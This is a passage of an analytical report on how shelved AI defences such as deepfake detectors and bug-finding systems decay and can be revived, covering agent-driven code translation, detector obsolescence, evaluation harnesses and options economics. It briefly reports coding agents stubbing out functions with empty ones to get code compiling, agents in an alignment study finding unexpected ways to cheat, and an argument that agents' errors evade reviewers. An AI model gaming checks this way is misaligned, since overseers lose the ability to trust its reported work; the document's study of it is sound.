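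Most of these failures come from missing explicit knowledge, such as a version number or the location of a file, rather than lost understanding. Somebody who sees the error message can often work out what is missing. The author could probably repair many of these notebooks in an afternoon. A stranger would take longer, but would know when he had found the missing information. Nobody in this study tried to repair the notebooks, so the 6 per cent measures how many survived without any care, not how many a competent person could revive.

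An organisation can prevent much of this damage by storing copies of the dependencies with the code, in a package that recreates the original environment. This costs far less than keeping a factory's tools in the desert, but it does not work for anything that someone else runs, such as an online database or an AI model that its provider may retire.

Understanding the analysis matters more for the 324 notebooks that ran but gave different results. A different result is harmless if the code draws random numbers or uses a database that has grown since publication. But it could also mean that the new environment has broken something, or that the published result was wrong. To tell which, a stranger has to know what the analysis was meant to find out and how much its answer could reasonably vary. Outsiders do sometimes manage this. Samuel and Mietchen mention an epidemiological paper whose notebook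 let others reproduce the calculations, which eventually led to the paper's retraction.

### What AI agents change

AI coding agents, which use a language model to write, run and correct code with little human help, have made some of this work much faster. In May 2026 Sumner used them to translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, and the translation took 11 days. He ran about 50 agent workflows, with up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude model working at once.

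The work went roughly as follows:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions down as a guide. Agents compiled a second document on how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.
2. He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448.
3. For each file, one agent wrote the translation and two others looked for faults in it. Another agent then made the corrections.
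4. The agents fixed about 16,000 errors that the Rust compiler had reported.
5. They ran Bun's existing tests and worked on the failures until every test passed on all six platforms.

Running the model would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's standard prices, or roughly 31 cents per line. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. His cost figure leaves out his own time, the later security reviews and the years spent writing the tests. The translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one, a safety check in the old code also carried out a necessary step. Rust drops such checks from finished versions of a program, so the step was lost too.

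Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner was using an unreleased Anthropic model, so he was describing his employer's product. An outside programmer, Simon Willison (2026), examined his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found a version of Bun that had not yet had a full release. This supports the claim that Anthropic was using the new version but not the claims about cost.

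Bun was in daily use and had never been shelved, so the case is weaker evidence about revival than the numbers make it seem. Bun's creator, Sumner, supervised the work and read much of the output. When he asked the agents to get the code to compile, they replaced troublesome functions with empty ones. He noticed and changed their instructions. The agents were new to the project, but they worked under someone who had a theory of the program in Naur's sense, as Naur recommended for training newcomers. Sumner also kept the old structure so that his team would still recognise the code.

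The tests were at least as important. They made almost 1.4 million checks on one platform, and because they were written in a different language from the code being translated, they worked equally well on the old and new versions. Much of what the team knew about how Bun should behave was therefore already written down in the tests. The owner of a shelved program with no tests could have agents run the old version and record what it does, but those records would include its mistakes, and somebody would still have to decide which behaviour to keep.

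Agents should therefore reduce the cost of reviving old software most where a computer can check the result, such as when finding a missing dependency or moving code out of an old language. Agents also make writing a new program, as Naur preferred, much cheaper than it was in 1985, though the new team still has to know what the program is for. An agent can read millions of lines of code and explain what they do, which would help with the problem Brothers described. But if the original programmers never recorded their reasons, the agent has to guess them, and it may be hard to tell whether a plausible guess is right.

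The notebooks that failed in 2023 would be a good place to measure the first kind of saving, since each has published results to check against. Testing Naur's claim would be harder, because agents would have to add a feature to a program whose team had dispersed, and a former member of that team would then have to review their design, as group A reviewed group B's.

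## AI-defence tools and teams: what would decay after shelving

A deepfake detector is a program that estimates whether a generative AI model made a video, image or recording. A stored copy would give the same answers in ten years, but those answers might be useless by then because people would be making fakes with newer generators.

A shelved detector would become obsolete if it missed newer fakes, even if it still caught those of its own period as well as ever and nobody had forgotten anything. Knowledge is lost when nobody left at the organisation can retrain the detector, choose sensible settings or tell whether its answers are right. The two problems are easy to confuse because fixing an obsolete detector usually requires new data and retraining, which somebody has to know how to do.

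Researchers have measured the obsolescence of detectors quite well, but the evidence that AI defences lose know-how is much weaker. The detection service TrueMedia and the bug-finding system ATLANTIS have both gone through something like shelving and revival, but neither case clearly shows that know-how was lost. The expectation that AI defences will lose know-how as older technologies did is therefore based mostly on analogy.

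### What there is to store

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni founded TrueMedia.org, a Seattle nonprofit, to detect deepfakes during the 2024 elections. According to its closure notice, *We're shutting down our deepfake detector and open-sourcing our technology* (2025), it analysed more than 60,000 images, videos and audio clips in less than a year. Etzioni told GeekWire that the service closed partly because it was expensive to maintain. Later in January 2025, TrueMedia released its detection models, the code of its web application and a bot that checked posts on X (*Open source release*, 2025).

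A working detection service has more parts than that, and some of them are hard to put in an archive:

| Part | Can the owner store it as a file? | What happens while it is shelved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Yes | It stays the same while generators change |
| Training data and the programs that prepare them | Yes, if privacy rules and licences allow | The fakes in it become old-fashioned |
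| Test set | Yes | It keeps producing the old score |
| Threshold above which a clip counts as fake | The number, yes; the reasons only if somebody writes them down | It may be wrong for new fakes |
| Operating procedure | Mostly | It refers to software, services and colleagues that have gone |
| Models that another company runs | No | The company may change or withdraw them |
| Users | A list of names at best | They find other tools and stop sending in suspicious clips |
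| The team's judgement | In part | People leave or get out of practice |

Judgement matters because a detector produces a score, and someone has to decide what that score means for a blurry clip that a newspaper wants to publish within the hour. In *UB's DeepFake-o-Meter democratizes deepfake detection* (University at Buffalo, 2024), the deepfake researcher Siwei Lyu says that journalists and police often have "to go through someone like me" for a verdict. He built a public website that combines several detectors to spare them that step, so he evidently thought software could take over some of this work.

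### Old detectors and new generators

Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent test in *DF26*. They tested nine video detectors presented in 2025 and 2026, all trained on a 2019 collection of videos with manipulated faces. They had an AI model describe 271 real five-second clips of a person speaking, then gave the descriptions to seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. With the open-source generators, they also made some fakes from a real clip's first frame. The resulting 2,420 fakes resembled the real clips in setting, framing and lighting, so a detector could not succeed just by noticing a different kind of scene.

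The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real clip. Guessing scores 50 per cent. The nine detectors scored between 75.6 and 94.3 per cent on a 2025 test set of swapped and animated faces, but between 44.0 and 69.7 per cent on the new fakes. The detector that had scored 94.3 per cent fell to 49.8. Another scored only 13.6 per cent on videos from the generator Grok Imagine, so it usually rated the genuine clip as more suspicious than the fake.

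*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports similar results. The seven detectors it tested averaged between 43.9 and 57.3 per cent on each of nine sources of generated video. With thresholds set to wrongly flag 5 per cent of real videos, they caught on average between 2.8 and 7.5 per cent of the fakes from each source, about as many as flagging 5 per cent of all videos at random would have caught.

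Audio detectors seem to have the same problem. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) reports that nine of 11 downloadable detectors classified between 47.6 and 62.9 per cent of clips correctly, and attributes the low scores to training on fakes made with systems from 2018 or earlier. The paper promotes a commercial detector, so its writers had a reason to emphasise the failures of free ones, but the scores come from a benchmark that Podonos publishes.

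### Obsolete or forgotten?

Shykula and colleagues also checked how much of the failure was due to old training data. They retrained the best-performing detector, GenD-PE, on clips of official statements from just one new generator, then tested it on the other clips, which showed people talking to a camera or in a studio. The table gives AUROC for four commercial generators absent from the training data, and the average over all ten sets of fakes.

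| Training data | Grok Imagine 1.0 | Kling 3.0 | Veo 3.1 | Wan 2.6 | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 face manipulations | 66.5 | 71.0 | 76.6 | 88.3 | 76.0 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 96.8 | 69.9 | 95.6 | 93.1 | 82.3 |
| Wan 2.2 | 88.5 | 50.6 | 80.5 | 87.8 | 76.6 |
| LTX 2.3 | 74.7 | 65.5 | 73.0 | 74.3 | 72.3 |

After training on HunyuanVideo, the detector became very good at spotting fakes from three of the four commercial generators. The researchers reasonably attribute much of the earlier failure to obsolete data.

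The experiment also comes close to the test of giving a veteran the job, because two of the researchers, Andrii Yermakov and Jan Cech, had helped design GenD-PE. The old version failed while they were available, so lost knowledge cannot have been the cause. With their help, the team then recovered much of the performance, apparently using only about 140 short clips. People who know the detector can therefore sometimes update it with little new data.

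In the other two rows, training on Wan 2.2 left the average almost unchanged and training on LTX 2.3 lowered it. The researchers do not explain why. A team that had retrained detectors many times might develop a feel for which new data would help, and a team working from an archive would lack that tacit knowledge. But this is speculation, and a newcomer with a good test set could also try all three and keep the best.

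She might also find that she was not allowed to use the data she had. The platform that supplied the commercial fakes permits the use of those clips only to evaluate a model, not to train or improve one.

Thresholds also go out of date. In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one version of a set of webcam videos and tested it on the next version, which showed different people and included fakes made with newer tools. The share of fakes it caught fell from 98.7 to 64.2 per cent. They give the gap between the versions as six months, but the dates they list, August 2024 and April 2025, are eight months apart.

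AUROC fell much less, from 99.7 to 90.2. The detector still scored most fakes as more suspicious than most real videos, but many fakes no longer scored high enough to cross the threshold. An owner could recover part of the loss without retraining by lowering the threshold, but this would cause more false alarms. To choose the new value, somebody needs fresh examples and a view on how many false alarms users will tolerate, and a record of the old threshold supplies neither.

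Richings and colleagues then tested whether the old detector was still a useful starting point for training a new one. It helped when they had new videos of only a few dozen people. With about 100 people or more, they got better results by starting from a general image-recognition model that had not been trained on deepfakes. The old detector was an especially poor starting point for detecting avatars, fake videos made from a single photograph, which its original training data had not included. On a combined measure of missed fakes and false alarms, starting from the old detector scored 61.7 for avatars, compared with 81.2 for the general model. A preserved detector may therefore be most useful in the first weeks after a new kind of fake appears, when there are few examples of it.

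Nobody has shown how a team could update a detector for future generators before disbanding. Fontana and Diko (2025), in *Revisiting Deepfake Detection*, trained detectors on seven years of faking methods in the order the methods appeared. Their updates were about 155 times faster than full retraining and preserved the ability to detect older fakes, but detection of future generators stayed close to chance. They suggest that every generator leaves its own imprint, though the HunyuanVideo result suggests that this is too strong for generators of the same period.

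### Test sets that keep passing

An owner who stored a detector with its test set could rerun the test every year and get the same excellent score. This would be worse than having no test, because it would look like evidence that the defence still worked. The nine detectors in *DF26* got misleadingly high scores even on a test set from 2025.

The staff also could not check the detector by watching the videos themselves. Volunteers in the same study, mostly students at technical universities, recognised 74.5 per cent of the fakes in the 2025 set but only 52.6 per cent of the new ones. They recognised 25.2 per cent of the fakes from one version of the LTX generator, about the rate at which they wrongly called real videos fake, so they could not tell them apart. Three detectors scored around 80 on those clips, apparently by using traces that people cannot see. Rocketdyne's engineers could learn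 a good deal by firing a gas generator, but a detector's output looks equally plausible whether it is right or wrong. To find out whether an old detector works, a new team must therefore generate its own fakes or collect some whose origin it knows.

Tests of AI models wear out in a different way, because the models become too good for them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

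1. METR estimates how long each task in its collection takes an expert.
2. It runs the model on the tasks and records successes and failures.
3. It fits a curve that gives the probability of success for each task length.
4. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

The last step needs long tasks that the model often fails. If the model succeeds at nearly everything, the crossing point lies beyond the hardest tasks, and the curve there is mostly guesswork. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It had expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228 only that January, and the number taking eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026).

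METR had to extend the collection again later in the year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the additions as much longer and more open-ended. Even then, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were getting harder to measure. METR's evaluators made these changes while they were using the tests. If an organisation had shelved the January collection, even with perfect records, within months its successors would have had tests too short to measure the best models.

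### The skill of running a test

A score also depends on the harness, the program that presents tasks to a model and sends its answers back. The best example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple two-dimensional games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal.

OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol did very badly on these games, so staff read through some of its attempts. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work the game out again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves when the record of the game grew too long. OpenAI turned on one setting that kept the reasoning and another that summarised old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the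 model produced about a sixth as much text.

In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features, the best score was 99.9 per cent. Those two results come from different settings for how long the model reasons. With the same setting for both harnesses, the gap ranged from about 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort:

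| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

A gap of this size could reverse a decision about whether a model is dangerous. An inexperienced team could follow the instructions for the plainer harness exactly, get a low score and see no sign that anything was wrong. The TEA laser's circuit diagram misled readers in a similar way. It was accurate but did not show how long the leads could be.

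The comparison with lost tacit knowledge is limited, because ARC Prize had not forgotten anything. It prefers the plain harness for comparing companies' models because it tests them all under the same conditions, and it considers the two harnesses suited to different questions. The missing knowledge was also easy to write down. It consisted of two settings, which OpenAI described in a short article, and ARC Prize now documents both approaches publicly.

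Diagnosing the problem took more skill than fixing it. Someone had to suspect that the poor score came from the test rather than the model, and then know where to look. OpenAI says a generic harness had caused it the same problem before, so experience probably helped. Its staff also knew how they had trained the model, and the company had an obvious interest in a higher score. The episode is good evidence that running AI tests takes skill, but no evidence that the skill cannot be recorded or that any team has lost it.

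### When the cloud or the model goes

The higher Astra score depends on reasoning that OpenAI stores and outsiders cannot see. If OpenAI withdraws the model, nobody else can repeat the test from the published code. Any defence that calls another company's model has the same weakness. Even if the developer keeps the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the defence's owner still has to persuade the developer to run the model again.

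In 2025, seven AI defences came out of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Each finalist team built a system that finds a flaw in a program, triggers it to prove it is real, then writes and tests a repair. All seven teams published their code, but more than six months later, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that the systems were still largely unusable outside the teams that had made them.

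The code still depended on cloud computers that the competition had supplied and then shut down. ATLANTIS, the winning system, had needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage, and it called the cloud provider's own software to add machines. Four of the seven teams had since released a version or a guide for running their system locally, but the winning team had not.

Chin and colleagues wrote a common framework that runs such systems on a single computer, then moved three of ATLANTIS's bug-finding programs into it. Once they had the framework, the work was modest:

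| Program | Time to move it |
|---|---|
| Java | About 1 person-day |
| Several languages | About 3 person-days |
| C and C++ | More than 4 person-days |

The revived system leaves out one technique, which caused compatibility problems and had contributed only 1.7 per cent of ATLANTIS's results in the competition. On a machine with 32 processor cores, the system found ten previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects. When the paper was written, maintainers had fixed three of the bugs, confirmed one and not yet responded about the other six.

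The revival of ATLANTIS was among the fastest so far. Most of the changes were to configuration files, connections and build processes, while the bug-finding methods barely changed. Very little of this work depended on tacit knowledge. But most of the people who did it worked at Georgia Tech, one of the institutions behind ATLANTIS, so it probably didn't test whether outsiders could rebuild the system. Chin and colleagues say the work required understanding the system's internal architecture, which is close to what Naur called having the theory of a program. Nobody has measured how long a team without that understanding would take.

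Their framework also makes it easier to replace a model that has been retired. Each program refers to a model by a general name, and the operator specifies in a settings file which model to use. This keeps the program running, but Chin and colleagues warn that different models or versions may produce different findings. A newer model might well find more bugs than the old one, but the owner would still need known bugs to test it on before relying on it.

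### TrueMedia's slow return

TrueMedia had a team of about 15, including volunteers and interns, according to GeekWire. In a group that small, one resignation can remove the only person who knows how to do something. After the closure, Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy took over the technology, and GeekWire reported that the school would help bring the service back online later in 2025.

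Georgetown got TrueMedia's former product manager, Sejin Paik, as well as its files. Paik wrote that she brought "a deep understanding of our users and the features that mattered most", which the released code would not have contained. Etzioni agreed to be an informal adviser. According to the McCourt School of Public Policy's *TrueMedia finds new home at Georgetown's McCourt School*, Paik would lead work with users, and Julie Kanzler Dang, a manager already at Georgetown, would lead technical development.

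On 1 December 2026, almost two years after the original service closed, TrueMedia was still inviting people to request access to a trial version. (Its website dates Georgetown's involvement from December 2025, which is hard to reconcile with GeekWire's report.) TrueMedia's *How It Works* describes checks on images and audio, with a forensics team to verify the detectors' findings. It does not mention video, which the old service handled. Video detectors' poor results on recent fakes would be a good reason to leave it out, though there may be other reasons.

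Lost know-how is not the only explanation for the two years. The original service had closed partly because it was expensive to run, and the new owner is a university whose staff have other work. Georgetown has also widened the project, which now checks whether written claims are true. Even the whole original team, on the same budget, would have had to update its models for fakes that did not exist in 2024. The case does show that released code and one experienced person were not enough for a quick return.

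When TrueMedia closed all accounts in January 2025, the hardest loss to replace may have been its users. They had sent it more than 60,000 suspicious items in under a year. A detector's owner needs new real-world fakes to retrain and test it, and an archive can't supply them.

### Can AI do the missing experts' work?

Shelving an AI defence is arguably safer than shelving a factory. Its files do not wear out like machinery, and trying it again does not require building a plant. AI agents have already translated a large program from one programming language to another in days. They may soon do much of what the departed specialists did, in which case losing those people would matter less every year.

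The strongest evidence for this view comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They asked AI agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in a language model, such as deceiving users, flattering them, or giving in to prompts designed to get round its safety training. The agents proposed training methods and data, trained the model, checked its scores on public benchmarks and repeated the process, while trying not to damage its general abilities.

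The agents found methods that worked for all ten. The improvements also appeared on tests the agents had not seen and on models about four and a half times larger. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, whereas human researchers closed 20 per cent. Such help would be useful to an organisation with no specialists left.

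Chen and colleagues caution that it is hard to measure whether automation speeds up alignment research as a whole, and they chose these ten failures because public benchmarks already measured them. In related work on automated researchers, Anthropic likewise says the method is practical where a computer can grade the outcome, so the bottleneck is moving to designing good tests. The agents in that project also found ways to cheat that the researchers had not expected.

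This limit is a problem for a shelved defence because its tests are among the first parts to go out of date. An agent could retrain an old deepfake detector until it scored perfectly on fakes from 2024, and it might still miss newer ones. METR has asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America, which was relaying a November 2026 report in MIT Technology Review. This may change soon, because models are improving quickly.

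Somebody also has to check the agents' work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when agents are under pressure to produce acceptable results, their mistakes will mainly be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. It adds that these mistakes may not resemble human ones, and that several agents may make the same mistake because they share training data and methods. These claims are argued rather than measured, but they apply most strongly to an organisation whose experienced reviewers have left.

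*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with or without language models. The models brought no significant gain on the main laboratory outcome, which is consistent with Collins's account of tacit knowledge. Language models had already beaten experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, but Hong and colleagues point out that such tests do not capture "hands-on skills and somatic tacit knowledge".

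The trial used models from mid-2025, and its non-significant result does not prove that their help was useless. Its participants were beginners, whereas a revival might employ trained technicians who lacked only the details of one process. The trial has little bearing on deepfake detectors, which take no manual skill to operate. It matters more for defences that include laboratory work, where new staff may still need practice at the bench even with a complete set of files and a capable AI adviser.

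## How much to spend on keeping a shelved AI defence revivable

A shelved prototype resembles a call option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share later at a fixed price. An organisation that stores a working deepfake detector pays a little each year to be able to deploy it if fakes become a serious problem. If they never do, it has lost only the cost of storage. The option is worth less if revival is slow, because the harm continues in the meantime, and even less if revival might fail.

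Economists use the same idea to explain why companies keep loss-making plants open. When metal prices fell sharply in the mid-1980s, most American copper and aluminium producers stayed in business. *The Options Approach to Capital Investment* (2009) argues that this was rational because workers from a closed plant would have scattered to other industries and towns, taking their specialised skills with them, and reassembling the business if prices recovered would have been expensive. The article adds that uncertainty makes an option more valuable, since its owner can use it if things turn out well and decline to if they don't. A defence may therefore be worth storing even if the average forecast of the threat would not justify deploying it.

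### Laying up a ship

A shipowner faces a similar choice when freight rates fall. She can keep sailing at a loss, lay the ship up and pay for basic upkeep, or sell it for scrap. Paxson (2016), in *Nordic Nugget*, describes an early model of this choice, which Jan Mossin published in 1968. Revenue moves up or down by one unit each period, and the owner does best by following two rules:

- Lay the ship up when revenue falls to (c₁ − c₂) − (¾c₃)^(1/3).
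- Reactivate it when revenue rises to (c₁ − c₂) + (¾c₃)^(1/3).

Here c₁ is the cost of running the ship, c₂ the cost of upkeep while it is laid up, and c₃ the combined cost of laying it up and reactivating it. In Mossin's example these are 25, 5 and 288, so the owner lays up at 14 and reactivates at 26. If switching cost nothing, she would do both at 20. The gap between the two thresholds is proportional to the cube root of c₃, so even a modest switching cost matters. Cutting c₃ to 48, a sixth of the original, only narrows the gap from 12 to 6.6. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, likewise found a significant gap even when the costs of entering and leaving a market were small.

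Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later published a fuller version in which a firm can own no ship, run one, lay it up or scrap it. Sødal (2003), in *Fuel Cells in Shipping*, reports their figures for a medium-sized oil tanker in 1992. It cost $40 million to buy and $4.4 million a year to run. Laying it up cost $0.2 million, upkeep $0.515 million a year and reactivation $0.79 million, and it would fetch $3.4 million as scrap. The best policy depends on how much the ship could earn in a year:

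| Yearly income | What the owner should do |
|---|---|
| Rises to $9.59 million | Buy a ship and run it |
| Rises to $4.62 million | Reactivate a laid-up ship |
| Falls to $3.32 million | Lay up an active ship |
| Falls to $2.99 million | Scrap a laid-up ship |

The owner of a laid-up tanker should return it to service at less than half the income that would justify buying a new one. Keeping that option costs her about half a million dollars a year. She should also keep an active tanker sailing until it loses almost $1.1 million a year, because rates may recover and she would have to pay both to lay it up and to reactivate it.

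If the danger from the threat takes the place of the freight rate, the model suggests that an organisation should not disband an AI defence team after one quiet year. But a shipowner can look up today's freight rate, whereas a defender may learn that a threat is serious only once it is doing harm. In the model, a ship can also earn money as soon as its owner pays to reactivate it, but an AI defence that takes a year to revive may miss the period when people need it most.

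### When nobody pays for upkeep

The tanker model holds the reactivation cost constant, which is reasonable only if the upkeep works. Sødal tried a version in which the ship could be laid up only once and cost 3 per cent more to run afterwards. This hardly changed the ship's value, but it made the owner slower both to lay up and to reactivate. For a ship that was more expensive to buy and cheaper to run, the same increase meant that laying it up was no longer worthwhile.

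The limits are easier to see with drillships, which drill for oil in deep water. Martin and Brandão, in *Oversupply of Offshore Drilling Rigs and Optimal Strategy*, applied the four-state model to conditions in 2018, assuming upkeep of about $5.5 million a year and a reactivation cost of $60 million. If upkeep exceeded about $7 million a year, or reactivation about $85 million, the owner would do better to scrap the ship than to lay it up.

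Real reactivation costs fall on both sides of that limit. Wilkie (2021), in *Offshore drillers start resuscitating idle drillships*, reports that in 2021 one company expected to pay $30 million to $45 million for each floating rig it had carefully preserved, while another estimated $60 million to over $100 million for its cold-stacked rigs, which have no crew. S&P Global (2024) estimates that reactivating a cold-stacked floating rig costs $70 million to $125 million and takes up to 18 months, and adds that the cost rises the longer a rig is idle. Forestieri (2025), in *Cold-stacked or dead-stacked*, estimates $40 million to $50 million and six months for two well-kept ships idle for about 18 months, but as much as $100 million to $150 million for ships idle much longer.

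These estimates are for different ships, and much of the money would go on machinery, so they do not measure how fast people lose knowledge. They do suggest that a shelved asset can expire, as many financial options do, once reviving it costs more than it is worth. Forestieri thinks some owners may leave such ships "dead-stacked", with minimal upkeep and little prospect of work. An AI archive that nobody has opened for five years may be in the same condition, but its deterioration is much harder to see.

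### A worked example

Suppose an organisation has built a defence against a threat that has a 15 per cent chance of arriving each year. Once the threat arrives, each month without the defence costs L million dollars. The organisation can keep the files in a cold archive, pay outsiders to rebuild the defence from the archive every year, or keep the team running. All the figures are invented.

| Method | Yearly spending | Delay after the threat arrives | Expected yearly cost ($ million) |
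|---|---|---|---|
| Cold archive | $0.1 million | 12 months | 0.1 + 1.8L |
| Archive with a yearly rebuild test | $0.8 million | 3 months | 0.8 + 0.45L |
| Running team | $4 million | None | 4 |

The 1.8 is 15 per cent of 12 months, and the 0.45 is 15 per cent of three months. The cold archive and the rebuild test cost the same when 0.1 + 1.8L = 0.8 + 0.45L, so L is about $0.52 million a month. Below that, the archive is cheapest. The rebuild test is cheapest from there up to about $7.1 million a month, and the running team is cheapest above that.

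Nobody can estimate L precisely, but a rough estimate is still useful because the rebuild test is the best option across a wide range of values. The choice of whose losses to count matters more. If a month of delay costs the public $2 million but the organisation only $0.2 million, an organisation that counts only its own losses will choose the cold archive, even though the rebuild test would be better for the organisation and the public combined.

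Other assumptions move the boundaries:

| Change to the example | Rebuild test becomes cheaper than the archive above | Running team becomes cheapest above |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.52 million a month | $7.1 million a month |
| Each year on the shelf adds two months to the untested archive's revival | $0.23 million | $7.1 million |
| Revival itself costs $5 million from the untested archive and $1 million from the tested one | $0.07 million | $6.8 million |
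| The threat is twice as likely | $0.26 million | $3.6 million |
| AI cuts both revival times to a quarter | $2.1 million | $28 million |

In the second row, the threat arrives after an average of 5.7 full years on the shelf. By then the untested archive takes about 23 months to revive instead of 12. In the third row, an archive can be a false economy even though delay does little harm, because the expected cost of revival, $0.75 million a year, is more than seven times the cost of storage.

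Faster AI agents make the cold archive a better choice. But attackers may have the same agents, and if those agents also made each month of delay four times as harmful, the two effects would cancel out and the organisation should choose as before. The calculation also depends on agents speeding up the whole revival. If they can rewrite the code in a day but people still need two months to find out whether it works, the delay will not fall to a quarter of its former length.

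The result changes if the threat moves so fast that the stored tool is useless. Suppose a new team would need 24 months to build a replacement, with or without the old files. Keeping nothing then has an expected cost of 3.6L a year. The archive costs $0.1 million more for no benefit, and a test that only restores the old tool wastes $0.8 million. Neither middle option is worth its cost, as with a drillship that is too expensive to reactivate. The organisation should keep nothing if L is below about $1.1 million and keep a running team if it is above.

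A yearly test might still be useful if the outsiders had to update the tool as well as restore it. If practising the update cut the delay to nine months, the test would be the cheapest choice between about $0.36 million and $2.4 million. A deepfake detector's training data go out of date quickly, so this is probably the only kind of rebuild test worth buying for one.

### What to preserve, and how

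Written records are the cheapest measure, but most experts write for people who already know the subject. Naur's second group of compiler programmers had the relevant documentation but did not see how to use it. An organisation could ask a newcomer to follow the instructions while the author watches in silence, then correct every passage where the newcomer gets stuck. For an AI defence, the file should include a complete software environment, the reasons for each threshold, the experiments that failed, and the output of every stage of the program on a few hundred clips. Samples from each stage of production might have helped the Fogbank team, and for software they cost almost nothing to keep.

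Recordings such as Lockheed's F-22 films are worth making because they take only a few hours of staff time, though nobody has yet tested them by building from them. An evaluator could record her screen while she investigates a suspicious score and say aloud what she is checking and why. A recording of OpenAI's search for the fault in its ARC-AGI-3 results, for instance, would show a beginner where an experienced tester looks first.

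There is better evidence for small regular production, from the missiles that had steady orders before 2022 and from Poland's TNT plant, though it preserves suppliers and customers as well as skill. It can also be expensive. Keeping the Pantex plant ready for a year cost $24 million. But a detection service has no minimum batch size, so one or two people could check a few real clips every week and retrain the model every few months. This would also keep some of the users who send in new fakes. TrueMedia lost those users when it closed.

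Overlap between old and new staff is the natural way to pass on unwritten knowledge, as the TEA laser and the Stinger suggest. Nobody has published the cost of this overlap, but the main expense is a second salary for some months. A detection specialist's successor should retrain a model and handle disputed clips while the specialist is still there to criticise her decisions. If the successor then has nothing to do, she will leave or get out of practice too, so overlap works best where some regular work continues.

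A second design protects against an unfixable fault in the first. NNSA spent $23 million on an alternative to Fogbank that remained a backup, but the money was not necessarily wasted. A backup AI defence would have to fail in different circumstances from the original. Two detectors trained on the same old fakes might both miss new ones, whereas a system that certifies recordings as genuine when the camera makes them does not depend on recognising fakes.

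Only a rebuild test by outsiders shows whether the other measures have worked. It is also easy to cut, as NNSA showed when it moved money from Fogbank's pilot plant to more urgent work. The test has to cover the whole job, unlike the partial rehearsals at the Nevada test site.

Software departments already run drills in which they restore a system from its backups. These drills are a good model for checking files and machines, but the people doing them usually know how the system works. There seems to be little published evidence about drills in which strangers restore a program whose team has dispersed. The closest thing to a large trial is the attempt to rerun thousands of biomedical notebooks. A drill on a clean computer would have revealed many of the gaps that kept the notebooks from running, while the researchers who wrote them could still fill those gaps.

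### A rebuild test for a deepfake detector

A yearly test of a shelved video detector could work as follows. The numbers are suggestions, and an organisation should set its own before the test begins.

1. **Participants.** Three machine-learning engineers and one person who checks videos for a living take the test. None of them has worked on the detector. A former member of the team watches without helping and notes every point at which she would have said something.
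2. **Materials.** They receive the archive, a normal computing budget, access to the public internet and any AI agents on general sale. They may not contact former staff. The organiser also blocks one outside service on which the detector depends, to imitate a supplier that has closed.
3. **Time limit.** They have three months, because that is the delay the organisation is counting on in the worked example.
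4. **Restoring the old tool.** Within the first month, the detector must give its original verdict on at least 99 per cent of the stored test clips.
5. **Updating it.** By the end, it must catch at least 80 per cent of 500 new fakes and wrongly flag no more than 5 per cent of 500 genuine clips. An independent person collects these clips, using generators released in the past year, and keeps them secret until the final day.
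6. **Diagnosis.** The participants must find and explain a fault that the organiser has planted, such as a setting that makes the scores look plausible but wrong.

The participants pass only if they meet all three standards. The fifth step is demanding, since the detectors in one recent study caught no more than 7.5 per cent of new fakes on average at the same rate of false alarms. If the standard were easier, the organisation could rely on a detector that misses most of the fakes in use.

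If they fail, the former team member should get a month to try with the same materials. If she succeeds, the archive lacks something she knows, and her notes are the best place to look for it. If she fails too, the tool is probably obsolete, and better documents won't make it useful again. The organisation should then pay for new research or stop paying for the archive.

Four people working for three months is one person-year of labour. If that costs $0.4 million with overheads, $0.3 million of the example's extra spending is left for computing, new clips, the former employee's time and corrections to the archive. The test also trains four more people who might help in a real revival, so it makes sense to recruit different people each year.

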